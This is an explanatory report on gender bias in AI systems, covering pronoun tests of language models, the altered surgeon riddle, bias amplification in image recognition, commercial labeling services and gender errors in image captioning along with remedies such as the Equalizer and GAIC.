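### "They" and newer pronouns in English

Models have improved most on English pronouns other than "he" and "she". Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, told models which pronouns a person uses and had them fill a gap in a sentence about that person. In 2023, the models in an earlier version of this test averaged 75.9 percent for "he" and "she", 31.0 percent for "they" and 7.6 percent for newer pronouns. By July 2025, accuracy without any worked examples was as follows, in percent:

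| Model | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 |

DeepSeek-V3's low initial score for "he" overstated its trouble with the word. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 77.9 percent for "he" and 99.7 percent for "they", so the original prompt probably hadn't made clear what kind of answer the test required. When a model is tested with a question in words, a low score may be due to the question as much as to the model's handling of gender.

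This task is also easy, since there is only one person and the text states the pronouns. Tang and colleagues reversed it by giving a name and a pronoun and asking for the person's gender "based on the pronouns". When a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7 percent of the time, while GPT-4o did so 98.2 percent of the time. When a man's name appeared with "she", Claude answered "female" 91.5 percent of the time. The name could outweigh the pronoun even though the question asked about the pronoun.

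Most people ask language models to summarize or rewrite text, not to resolve pronouns. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write 640 short texts, and in April 2025 asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each as a news report and as a humorous piece. The models got the person's gender wrong in fewer than 5 percent of cases when the original contained "he" or "she", but often added a gender when it contained "they" or no pronoun. They followed stereotypes for nouns that carry one, such as "nurse" and "doctor", and leaned toward "he" for nouns that don't, such as "healthcare worker".

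Some changes were unrelated to jobs. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", but in GPT-4o's news report, dinner is ready when "her husband" comes home. The model evidently treated anyone with a husband as a woman. Gemini sometimes treated singular "they" as plural, and changed a new neighbor, Mr. Jackson, to "the Jacksons".

### The leading models of 2026

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published WinoBias or Winogender results for the year's leading models. The Qwen models improve steadily with size, which suggests that the leading models would have small gaps on clean sentences, but nobody has shown this.

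The nearest evidence comes from a different task. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often ten models went against the stereotype when attributing stereotypically masculine and feminine phrases to a gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much more often for feminine phrases (0.31) than for masculine ones (0.01), while Mistral Small 4 showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference between the two kinds of phrase, but they seldom went against the stereotype for either, with scores of around 0.1.

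Results also vary among reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so influence what it learns to write. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them on Winogender. Six leaned male, four leaned female, and six showed no measurable preference. But three of those last six significantly preferred stereotypes in another test, StereoSet.

### The surgeon who is the boy's father

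In one riddle, a father and son are in a car accident. The father dies, and at the hospital the surgeon sees the boy and cries out, "He is my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Rudinger and colleagues opened their paper with this riddle because people who miss the answer have usually assumed that surgeons are men. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) includes it among the riddles used to test GPT-3.

An altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, yet several models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used such puzzles along with altered cases from medical ethics. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they report that they ran each question ten times on seven models and that the models often gave "the 'expected' answer" instead of adapting to the details.

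This error is the reverse of the ones in WinoBias. The model treats a man in a mostly male job as a woman, which neither a stereotype nor a male default can explain. The model may have memorized the riddle and be repeating its answer. Developers may also have overcorrected, training models so heavily against treating surgeons as men by default that the models now treat them as women.

Memorization explains more of the evidence than training against gender stereotypes does. Soffer and colleagues found similar mistakes in ethics cases where the text had already resolved the usual dilemma, and training against gender stereotypes would not cause those. Some answers to the altered riddle also included a second father who had died in a crash. The altered version mentioned no crash, so that detail can only have come from the original riddle.

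In another version of the riddle, the mother dies and the surgeon is the father. In *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, a user reports that ChatGPT correctly answered "father" but then added the original moral about people assuming that surgeons are male, which makes no sense when the surgeon is a man. A model that had learned to associate surgeons with women should have had more difficulty with the answer. ChatGPT seems to have been reciting the original riddle's explanation, though a single conversation is weak evidence.

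Anthropic seems to have treated the problem as one of familiar puzzles. Willison (2025) quotes an instruction from Claude's system prompt, the text it receives before each conversation. The instruction, which doesn't mention gender, tells Claude that when a user presents a classic puzzle, it must first quote every condition word for word to check that it is "not dealing with a new variant".

Overcorrection may still occur elsewhere. Marcuzzi and colleagues also had their five models choose whether a man or a woman should receive a benefit or opportunity, and all five favored women on clean text. The smallest Qwen model showed almost no preference, while Mistral favored women in about 69 percent of its choices. Yet these models followed stereotypes about women's and men's jobs in WinoBias. Training may have taught them to favor women when a question is openly about treating people fairly,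 without changing which gender they associate with carpenters and housekeepers. The reward models also show little sign of a general push against stereotypes, since 12 of the 16 preferred the stereotype on StereoSet and none preferred its opposite.

A better test would put a surgeon who is explicitly a boy's father into stories that don't resemble the riddle, and a father who is a nurse into stories that do. If models call the surgeon a woman only when the story resembles the riddle, and also call the nurse a woman, the cause is memorized text. If they call the surgeon a woman whatever the story, the cause is overcorrection.

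## Image recognition that exaggerates its training data

The Winogender figures for female managers measured different things, so they could only illustrate how a program might exaggerate a skew in its data. Image recognition allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can count men and women the same way in the training pictures and in a program's answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a year before the same five researchers published WinoBias. They used the term "bias amplification" for cases where a model's output is more skewed by gender than its training data.

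### Cooks in the training data and in the predictions

The study covers two tasks. In the first, a program names the activity in a photograph from the imSitu collection and fills in the activity's roles, such as who is cooking and with what tool. The researchers removed activities that don't involve people, such as wagging, which left 212 activities and about 60,000 pictures. In the second, a program lists which of 66 kinds of object a photograph contains and whether the person in it is a man or a woman. These photographs come from COCO, which Burns and colleagues later used for captioning. COCO's object labels don't record gender, so the researchers took it from the captions by the same rule as Burns and colleagues.

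Both programs score combinations, such as "cooking" with "woman". Part of each score depends on the picture, and part is a fixed amount the program learned for that combination. The fixed part helps when a detail is unclear. For example, a program that has recognized cooking can guess that a blurred object is a spatula, and it can guess that a blurred cook is a woman in the same way.

To measure the skew, Zhao and colleagues gave every activity or object *o* a bias score for each gender *g*:

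b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that combine the two and the sum runs over both genders. Women were 66 percent of the cooks in the training pictures, so the score for cooking and women was 0.66. In the program's predictions it was 0.84, an amplification of 0.18.

The paper's abstract describes the same result with the figures 33 and 68 percent, which are easy to misread. They are differences between women's and men's shares, about 66 minus 33 in training and 84 minus 16 in the predictions. The training pictures had two female cooks for every male one, and the predictions had more than five.

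The mean amplification averages such changes over all activities or objects:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ_g Σ_o [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], for pairs where b*(o, g) > 1/|G|.

Here b* is the score in training, b̃ the score in the predictions, |O| the number of activities or objects and |G| the number of genders. With two genders, the condition picks out whichever one makes up more than half of the training pictures for that activity or object. The results on pictures the programs had not seen were as follows:

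| | imSitu activities | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Share that favored men in training | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Share with any amplification | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean amplification where one gender had over 70% in training | 0.072 | 0.081 |

The paper's results table gives 0.032 for COCO, a small inconsistency. In imSitu, fewer than half the activities showed any amplification, so the average must come from large changes in some of them. Men's share of people serving fell from 40 to 12 percent, and their share of people tuning something rose from 88 to 100 percent.

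The changes for cooking and serving went toward women, so a male default cannot explain them. In COCO, a male default is harder to distinguish from amplification, because men were the majority for most objects and a general preference for "man" would also count as amplification.

### Why picking the likeliest answer exaggerates

A program can exaggerate its training data even if it has learned the proportions perfectly. Suppose there are 100 pictures of cooks, 66 of them women and 34 men, and nothing in the pictures shows their gender. A program that has learned these proportions from its training data gives each picture a probability of 0.66 for "woman" and 0.34 for "man". If it always picks the likelier answer, it labels all 100 cooks "woman", which raises the share of women from 66 to 100 percent and mislabels all 34 men.

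If the program instead drew its answers at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would write "woman" about 66 times and "man" about 34 times, so there would be no amplification. But it would label about 22 of the women as men and about 22 of the men as women, making about 45 errors instead of 34. It could also give a different answer each time it saw the same picture. Picking the most likely answer is better if only total errors count, but it puts every error on the smaller group.

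Real collections mix clear pictures with unclear ones. If the program in this example recognized gender perfectly in the clear pictures and had no evidence in the unclear ones, it would reach the 84 percent that Zhao and colleagues found for cooking when just over half the pictures were unclear.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, tested whether this forced choice explains all of the amplification in imSitu. They added up the model's probabilities instead of counting its top answers. In the made-up example, that would give exactly 66 percent women and no amplification. In the real model, the mean amplification was 0.097 using top answers and 0.032 using probabilities, so about a third of the amplification was already in the probabilities.

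Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities to match the training proportions. This reduced the amplification in the probabilities from 0.032 to almost zero, but the amplification in the top answers fell only to 0.067. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having to choose one answer. They suspect the rest arose because the model fit its training data too closely and became overconfident, although Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, later found only a weak relation between overconfidence and amplification.

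### Constraints on the whole test set

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that changes how the trained program chooses its answers, without retraining it. For each activity or object, men's share in the predictions must stay within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. Because this rule applies to shares across many pictures, the method works on the whole test set at once.

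The method starts with the program's ordinary answers. If too few of the predicted cooks are men, the method raises the score of "man" with "cooking" and lowers that of "woman" with "cooking", by the same amounts for every picture, and the program chooses again. This repeats until all the shares are within the margin, up to a limit of 100 rounds. Answers change first where the two scores were already close.

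On the test pictures, mean amplification fell 40.5 percent in imSitu, from 0.042 to 0.025, and 47.5 percent in COCO, from 0.040 to 0.021. Overall recognition scores fell by less than 0.2 points. But the remedy left much of the amplification in place. Men's share of the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 percent, compared with 33 percent in training, and 102 imSitu activities were still outside the margin, down from 149.

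The method also has practical problems. It needs a complete test set to adjust, which a service that describes photographs as people upload them doesn't have. It also assumes that new pictures have the same mix of men and women as the training pictures. On photographs from a men's cooking class, it would push the program to label most of the men as women.

Even if the training and test images have the same gender mix, the training ratio may be a poor target. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), removing amplification reduces a bias only to the level already present in the training set. Two thirds of the cooks in imSitu are women because of the photographs its makers found on the web. A program could match the training ratio exactly and still misidentify the gender of many people, as long as its errors about men and women balanced out.

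### Base rates and direction

In COCO, 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as biased toward men. But the whole collection has about two and a half times as many men as women, so 56 percent is well below the share expected if ovens had no connection with gender. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) points out that the program had learned to associate ovens with women. It predicted men with ovens 10 percentage points too rarely, and the measure recorded this exaggeration as a reduction in bias.

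The measure can also give very different scores to models that make the same number of mistakes. In one of their examples, two groups have 50 people each, and 40 people in the first group perform some task, compared with 10 in the second. A model that wrongly predicts that nobody in the second group performs the task makes 10 mistakes and scores 0.2. A model that wrongly predicts that everyone in the first group performs it also makes 10 mistakes but scores only 0.033.

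Another problem is that the measure cannot show whether objects influenced the program's gender predictions or the reverse. In COCO, men made up 70 percent of the people with keyboards in the training data but 83 percent in the predictions. The program might have predicted a man because of the keyboard, or a keyboard because of the man. To find out, Wang and Russakovsky compared the predictions with the true labels of the test pictures. When a picture really contained a keyboard, the program predicted a man 78 percent of the time, which was too often. When a picture really contained a man, it predicted a keyboard less often than it should have, so the fault was in how it predicted gender.

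Their replacement measure keeps the two directions apart. For each pair of a gender and an object, the change is

P(predicted gender | true object) − P(true gender | true object)

when the object influences the gender, and

P(predicted object | true gender) − P(true object | true gender)

when the gender influences the object. The change counts as amplification if it strengthens the association in the training data. A gender and an object count as associated if they occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, which corrects the mistake about ovens.

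They checked the measure by covering the people in COCO pictures before training a model. Amplification from objects to gender rose from 0.027 with the people visible to 0.049 with them fully covered, while amplification from gender to objects fell slightly, as expected if the model relies more on context when less of the person is visible.

On COCO, the 2017 program predicted a man in 75.6 percent of the pictures, although only 71.2 percent showed one. Wang and Russakovsky raised the score a picture needed to count as showing a man until the overall proportion was right. This reduced amplification, by the original measure, from 0.040 to 0.001, a much larger drop than the constraints had achieved. Developers can set the threshold in advance, so the method also works on one picture at a time.

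Much of the amplification in COCO thus seems to have been a mild male default. Men were the majority for nearly all the objects, so mislabeling a few extra women as men raised the score for most of them. Stereotypes may still have played a part, because exaggeration for some objects and the reverse for others could cancel out in the average of 0.001. A male default doesn't explain why the 2017 program linked knives, forks and spoons to women even more strongly than its training data did.

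A male default can also cancel out in an average. If half the jobs in a test are mostly male and half mostly female, a general preference for "he" exaggerates the skew in the first half and reduces it in the second. Wang and Russakovsky saw roughly this when a version of BERT filled in missing pronouns and occupations. Compared with US employment statistics, the pronouns showed no amplification overall (−0.125), even though the model favored "he" in general. Compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", the same answers showed an amplification of 0.137.

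The choice of baseline matters as much for image generators. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares their output with employment statistics. Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in US jobs by 43.8 percent, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. This comparison cannot show whether a generator exaggerated its training data, which may have been more or less skewed than the job market.

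### When the training data is balanced

If programs exaggerate imbalances in their training data, one could try removing the imbalances first. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues discarded pictures until men and women appeared about equally often with each COCO object or imSitu activity. They then trained programs to name only the objects or activities, not anyone's gender.

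The older measure did not work here because these programs did not predict gender. The researchers instead measured leakage, which is how well a separate program can guess the gender of the person in a picture from a list of labels alone. The label "plate" is a clue, for example, because women outnumber men in COCO's pictures with plates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

They measured leakage from the true labels and from the recognition program's output. The program makes mistakes, which blur the clues, so a fair comparison requires true labels with as many mistakes. The researchers flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the program. Amplification is the leakage from the program's output minus the leakage from these altered labels. The figures are percentages of correct guesses:

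| Training pictures | True labels | Labels with random mistakes | Program's output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, all | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing worked on the labels themselves, which afterward revealed almost nothing about gender. It made no real difference to the amplification.

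Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabeled things in the pictures. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures but aren't labeled. The program may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in the collection as a whole, the program will then predict cooking too often in pictures of women.

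Two features of the experiment may have inflated the figures. The guessing program received only yes-or-no values for the true labels but detailed scores for the recognition program's output, and those scores can carry extra clues. The balanced COCO set was also only about a quarter of the original size, and programs trained on it were less accurate. The explanation is just as plausible despite these problems, but the 10 or 20 points do not measure exaggeration alone.

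Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) provide more direct evidence in *DPA*. They trained two models to recognize gender and objects on COCO pictures balanced for 12 objects, and estimated how much of each decision about gender came from outside the person's outline. For one model, the figure was 46 percent with the person visible and 49 percent with the person's whole area covered. In one example picture, the model relied increasingly on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 balanced objects. Two of the older measures, including the original one from 2017, gave exactly zero amplification in all of these tests because they are based on the assumption that balanced labels leave no bias to amplify.

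Tokas and colleagues propose a measure that combines leakage with direction, and *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the measurement of direction to captions. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) still relies on leakage and repeats the point that artificially balancing the data does not remove this type of bias.

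The constraints from 2017 also look less effective when measured by leakage. In a COCO program that named both objects and gender, they left amplification almost unchanged, moving it from 12.85 to 13.15. This is unsurprising, since they correct the number of men and women in the answers but do not change the program's internal representation of the pictures.

Wang and colleagues had more success with adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict gender from the recognition program's internal representation, while the program is trained to recognize objects and make that prediction fail. For programs that named only objects or activities, this cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 in COCO, where F1 fell by 1.2 points, and from 20.47 to 6.63 in imSitu, where F1 fell by 2.3 points. Covering each person with a black box did worse in COCO. It left an amplification of 5.29 and lowered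 F1 by 12 points, and the network predicting gender was still right 64 percent of the time.

### Members of Congress in commercial services

Companies have sold image labeling as a ready-made service since about 2016. Outsiders can't calculate amplification for these services because they don't know the training data, but they can submit pictures and compare the labels. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) did this in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, using photographs of members of the 115th US Congress. The official portraits suit this test because everyone has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera. The researchers also used 9,250 pictures that the members had posted on Twitter, each checked by at least three people.

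Google Cloud Vision, the main service in the study, recognized women less often than men:

| Pictures | Women recognized | Men recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Twitter pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |

The service reported a man in only 1.8 percent of the portraits that did not show one, so most of the women it missed must have received no gendered label, rather than being labeled as men.

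Schwemmer and colleagues also estimated that, after controlling for age, race and party, a woman's portrait received 5.3 labels about physical traits and a man's 1.8. Women received 3 occupation labels by the same estimate, and men 4.7. "Television presenter" was the only occupation the service gave more often to women. Men more often received labels such as "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". The service also labelled women "girl" and men "gentleman".

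Many of these labels were correct, and people who checked the service's labels usually agreed with them. The bias was in which correct labels the service returned, which an accuracy score would not measure. The service gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half the women but hardly any of the men, although women were only about 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair.

The services from Amazon and Microsoft showed similar patterns. Amazon's labeled some of the men "attorney" or "executive" and some of the women "teen" or "kid", although nobody in the portraits was younger than 34. Microsoft's labeled portraits of women "cake" and "kitchen", although the portraits showed no food or kitchen. Those two labels are wrong, and they look like the effect Wang and Russakovsky describe, in which a person's gender influences which objects a model predicts.

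Biased labels can also mislead researchers who use these services. About 5 percent of the pictures that congresswomen posted received the label "girl", compared with 1.5 percent of those that congressmen posted. A researcher might conclude that the women posted more pictures of children, when they may only have posted more pictures of themselves.

### Google stops labeling gender

Google's switch from "man" and "woman" to "person" took effect on February 19, 2020. Google explained in its Cloud *Vision release notes* that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and the notes up to December 2024 record no reversal. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a researcher, welcomed the change when he spoke to VentureBeat. In a 2019 study, he and his colleagues had found that services from Amazon, Microsoft and others classified more than 95 percent of cisgender men and women correctly but misidentified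 trans men as women 38 percent of the time. The services misclassified everyone who identified as neither a man nor a woman, because they had no label for them.

Wang and Russakovsky note that a program that never predicts gender cannot exaggerate the link from objects to gender, so the change removes that error completely. It does not stop gender from influencing other labels. The programs that Wang and colleagues trained on balanced data never predicted gender either, but their object labels still revealed the gender of the people pictured. A service that uses "person" instead of "man" or "woman" can still label a congresswoman "hairstyle" and "television presenter".

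## Captioning models that call women men

A labeling service can drop "man" and "woman" from its labels, but a captioning program has to call the person in the picture something. The program that Burns and colleagues tested in 2018 described about a third of the women as men, but rarely made mistakes about men. They suspected that it was inferring gender from the objects around the person, so they trained it to rely on the person instead. Later researchers found that this training corrected many of the gendered words but made the rest of the caption more stereotyped.

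### How 12.8 percent hides 34 percent

The program was based on Show and Tell, a widely used design that writes a caption word by word, with each word depending on the ones before it. Captions usually mention the person near the start, so the choice of "man" or "woman" can influence all the later words.

Burns and colleagues first trained the program on the whole COCO collection and then on the pictures that the human captions marked as showing a man or a woman, with roughly three men for every woman. On test pictures with a similar mix, the results in percent were:

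| People in the pictures | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 |
| Men | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |

The overall error rate was 12.8 percent. From these figures, one can work out that women made up about 29 percent of the test pictures:

0.288 × 34.1 + 0.712 × 4.2 = 12.8.

In 1,000 such pictures, the program would misname about 98 of the 288 women and 30 of the 712 men. Women are less than a third of the people but account for more than three quarters of the errors. If half the people were women, the same error rates would average 19.2 percent, close to the 19.3 percent that Burns and colleagues measured on their balanced set.

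### Motorcycles, kitchens and umbrellas

These errors could come from a male default, stereotypes about the setting, or both. Burns and colleagues give figures for particular objects that help separate the two causes.

When human captions mentioned a person with a motorcycle, they used a male word in 40 percent of cases, while the program did so in 81 percent. Most of the increase probably came from the program writing "man" where people had written a neutral word such as "person", rather than from calling women men. The other 60 percent of human captions included neutral words as well as female ones, and the program gave the wrong gender in only 8.3 percent of the motorcycle pictures.

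Captions of kitchen pictures are better evidence of a male default. Human captions of these pictures mentioned 0.95 women for every man, a far higher ratio than in the collection as a whole. If the program had associated kitchens with women, it should have raised that ratio further, but its captions mentioned only 0.59 women for every man. For pictures with umbrellas, the program instead overused female words, which appeared in 64 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent in the human captions. It described one man with an umbrella as a "woman".

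Burns and colleagues tested which part of a picture most affected the gendered word by dividing each picture into a ten-by-ten grid and blacking out one square at a time. The square whose loss most reduced the probability of "man" or "woman" lay on the person in 42.8 percent of the pictures, compared with 21.3 percent for a randomly chosen point. The program therefore did use the person, but in more than half the pictures something else mattered most. For women this was more often an umbrella, a bench or a suitcase, and for men a truck, a couch or a pizza. A program can also get the gender right this way, as when it wrote "man" for a male tennis player based on something other than the player.

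They also covered the people completely and left the rest of the picture visible. The program then mentioned more than 3.45 men for every woman. It chose "man" at least as often as one would expect from the training pictures, which fits the idea that programs fall back on what was common in their data.

### The Equalizer

A captioning program learns by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the program gives a low probability to the words that people wrote. If someone wrote "man" about a snowboarder whose gender nobody could see, the program reduces the ordinary loss by guessing "man" too. Burns and colleagues added two more losses and called the resulting program the Equalizer.

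The first, the Appearance Confusion Loss, applies to copies of the training pictures in which the person's outline has been filled with the picture's average color. At each point where the human caption has a gendered word, the loss is

C = | p(woman) − p(man) |,

where p is the probability that the program gives to the word. If the program gives "man" 0.6 and "woman" 0.1 when the person is hidden, the loss is 0.5. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.45 or both are 0.05. The program therefore gains nothing by using a snowboard to choose between them.

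That loss alone could produce a program that never commits itself. The second, the Confident Loss, applies to the original pictures. For a picture of a woman it is

F = p(man) / (p(woman) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a picture of a man, the two probabilities change places. If a picture shows a woman and the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the loss is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if they were 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93. The program has to favor the right gender over the wrong one, but it remains free to write "person".

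The total loss is the ordinary loss plus the Confident Loss plus ten times the Appearance Confusion Loss. Burns and colleagues compared the Equalizer with versions that used only one of the new losses, and with two simpler remedies. One showed the program as many pictures of women as of men. The other multiplied the ordinary loss for "man" and "woman" by ten. The results in percent were:

| Program | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: no gender | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: no gender | Error, all | Error, balanced set |
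|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Equal numbers | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 18.3 |
| Gender words × 10 | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Confident Loss only | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Confusion Loss only | 46.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
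| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

The Equalizer called 13.0 percent of women men, compared with 34.1 percent for the original program. About half of this 21-point drop came from more captions with the right gender and half from more captions with none. Among women whose captions gave a gender, the original program was wrong about 42 percent of the time and the Equalizer about 18 percent, so the improvement did not come only from writing "person" more often. The same error rate for men rose from 5 percent to 7 percent, which was still lower than the rate for women.

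Most of the gendered words that disappeared were from captions of men. The share of men correctly called men fell by 16 percentage points, nearly all because captions switched to neutral wording. Some of those neutral captions may have been appropriate, since the pictures included people whose gender was hard to see. But in the paper's shorter version, Burns and colleagues found that the share of men described without a gender rose from 8.1 to 18.5 percent even in pictures where at least four of the five annotators had mentioned a gender. In those pictures, the share of correct captions rose from 62.8 to 74.6 percent for women and fell from 86.2 to 75.9 percent for men.

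The score on METEOR, which compares a program's captions with human ones, fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3. Burns and colleagues suggest that the Equalizer loses points for writing "person" where people wrote "man" or "woman".

The Equalizer also kept using context. In the test with blacked-out squares, the most important square for the word "man" lay on the person in 51.1 percent of pictures, up from 40.4 percent. When people were completely covered, its captions still mentioned about two men for every woman, although the Appearance Confusion Loss had trained it to treat "man" and "woman" equally in that situation. For umbrella pictures, errors fell from 30.3 to 17.6 percent, but the ratio of women to men in its captions moved further from the ratio in human captions.

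### Why equal numbers barely helped

Showing the model equal numbers of men and women lowered its error for women by only 0.3 points, so having seen more men probably wasn't the main reason it called women men.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the balance was still wrong for particular objects. Suppose a collection has 300 men and 100 women, and 90 of the men and 10 of the women are on motorcycles. Showing a program each woman three times makes the totals equal, but the riders are then 90 men and 30 women, so three quarters of them are still men. Removing every such association would require balancing every object, setting and activity, which is impractical in a large collection.

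This explains why a stereotype about motorcycles would survive, but not why a general preference for "man" would. When the people in the pictures were covered, the program trained on balanced pictures also mentioned more than 3.45 men for every woman. A likely reason is that it had first trained for a million steps on the whole collection, then for another 500,000 on the balanced pictures, so it may have kept its earlier preference for "man". A fair test of whether balancing changes the overall count would use balanced pictures from the beginning.

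Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, repeated the experiment on a different captioning program, also first trained on the unbalanced collection, and got the same result. They trained it further on 4,000 pictures of women and 4,000 of men, and the share of women it called men fell from 25.1 to 24.3 percent.

### What the annotators wrote

Some of the association between men and motorcycles comes from the annotators, not the pictures. In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) examined how five annotators described the same person in COCO. In one blurred picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, nothing shows the rider's gender, yet three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For a picture of someone curled up under a blanket, three of its five annotators wrote "woman"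 or "girl". These annotators inferred gender from context, as the captioning model later did.

Annotators also misnamed people whose gender was plain. Two of the five who described a woman in a wetsuit carrying a surfboard called her a man. Bhargava counted the COCO pictures where one annotator disagreed with the other four. In 77 pictures, four annotators wrote a female word and one wrote a male word. The reverse happened in 47. Relative to the number of pictures where all five agreed (3,012 of women and 5,058 of men), a lone dissenter was nearly three times as common for women.

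Such open contradictions are rare. Bhargava found about 600 in a training collection of more than 118,000 pictures, and the usual labeling rule discards them because their captions contain words for both genders. Guesses are harder to detect when the annotators agree. They stay in the training data, so the program learns to infer gender from context, and in the test data, so it scores better when it does. For example, a program that wrote "woman" for the motorcyclist would be marked wrong.

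However, bad labels cannot account for most of the errors about women. Tang and colleagues had three people check 200 pictures labeled "women" and 200 labeled "men". The checkers confirmed 92 percent of the "women" labels and 95 percent of the "men" labels. In most of the rest, the person's gender was unclear.

Bhargava also tried separating the two decisions. One program wrote captions without gendered words, and another was given only the part of the picture containing the person and labeled them "male", "female" or neither. On pictures of women, the second program was right 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.3 percent for an ordinary captioning program that was given the whole picture. On pictures of men, both were right about 85.5 percent of the time.

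The pictures therefore contained evidence about the women that the captioning program had not used. Removing the context may not explain all of the improvement, because the second program's training also weighted mistakes about women three times as heavily as mistakes about men. When people's gender was unclear, the ordinary program labeled 55 of them as men and 11 as women. The second program, which saw only the person, labeled 48 as men and 22 as women, so it also leaned toward men when the evidence was weak.

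### Test pictures that remove the advantage of guessing

Most captioning tests use pictures with the same imbalance as the training pictures, so a program that guesses gender from context will often be right. Bhargava therefore selected 113 test pictures of women in settings where the training captions mostly mentioned men, and 69 of men in settings where they mostly mentioned women. Her two-part system matched the human captions of these pictures better than the ordinary program did. It did slightly worse over the whole test set, because the stereotype usually helps there.

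Tang and colleagues built two larger tests, COCO-GB V1 and V2. For V1 they chose 500 pictures of women and 500 of men from the standard test set so that each kind of object appeared about equally often with both. In the standard training pictures, 90 percent of object types appear more often with men. V2 is harder because it rearranges the training and test pictures so that the test contains many combinations that are rare in training, such as women with skateboards.

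The average error rate of the tested captioning programs rose from 7.7 percent on the original test pictures to 12.1 percent on V1. The error rate of AdapAtt, the program that misnamed women most often, rose from 5.5 to 15.3 percent. On V1 it misnamed 26.8 percent of women and 3.8 percent of men. If a quarter of the people in the original test were women, as in COCO overall, its error rate on that test would have been about 9.6 percent at these rates, not 5.5. V1's larger share of women can therefore explain only part of the rise. The rest must come from the choice of pictures, most likely because the objects in them no longer indicated the right gender.

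V1 does not cleanly separate stereotypes from a male default. Across all the programs, the average error was 16.7 percent for women and 7.7 percent for men. A program with a male default would show this pattern, but so would one that gave each person the gender most often seen with the nearby objects, because that gender is male for nine out of ten objects.

The study also found that the standard scores for caption quality barely reflect these errors. AdapAtt scored about as well as its competitors. Tang and colleagues then examined four programs trained directly to raise one of these scores, CIDEr, which rewards similarity to human captions. In three of the four, errors about women became more common, by 5.1 points on average. One wrong word lowers a caption's score only slightly, so training to raise the score does little to discourage such errors.

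Their own remedy, GAIC, works without outlines of the people. It finds the parts of the picture that the program used to choose the gendered word, covers them, and trains the program to describe the covered picture with "person" in place of "man" or "woman". The loss goes up if the program had relied on, say, a laptop, because it can no longer see the laptop it has to describe. The rest of the caption is still easy to write if it had relied on the person. On V1, GAIC reduced the share of women called men from 25.1 to 16.9 percent, and to 13.1 percent when a tenth of the pictures came with outlines, while errors about men hardly changed. On V2, errors about women fell from 28.3 to 18.0 percent, but errors about men rose from 4.9 to 10.7 percent.

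### The other words in the caption

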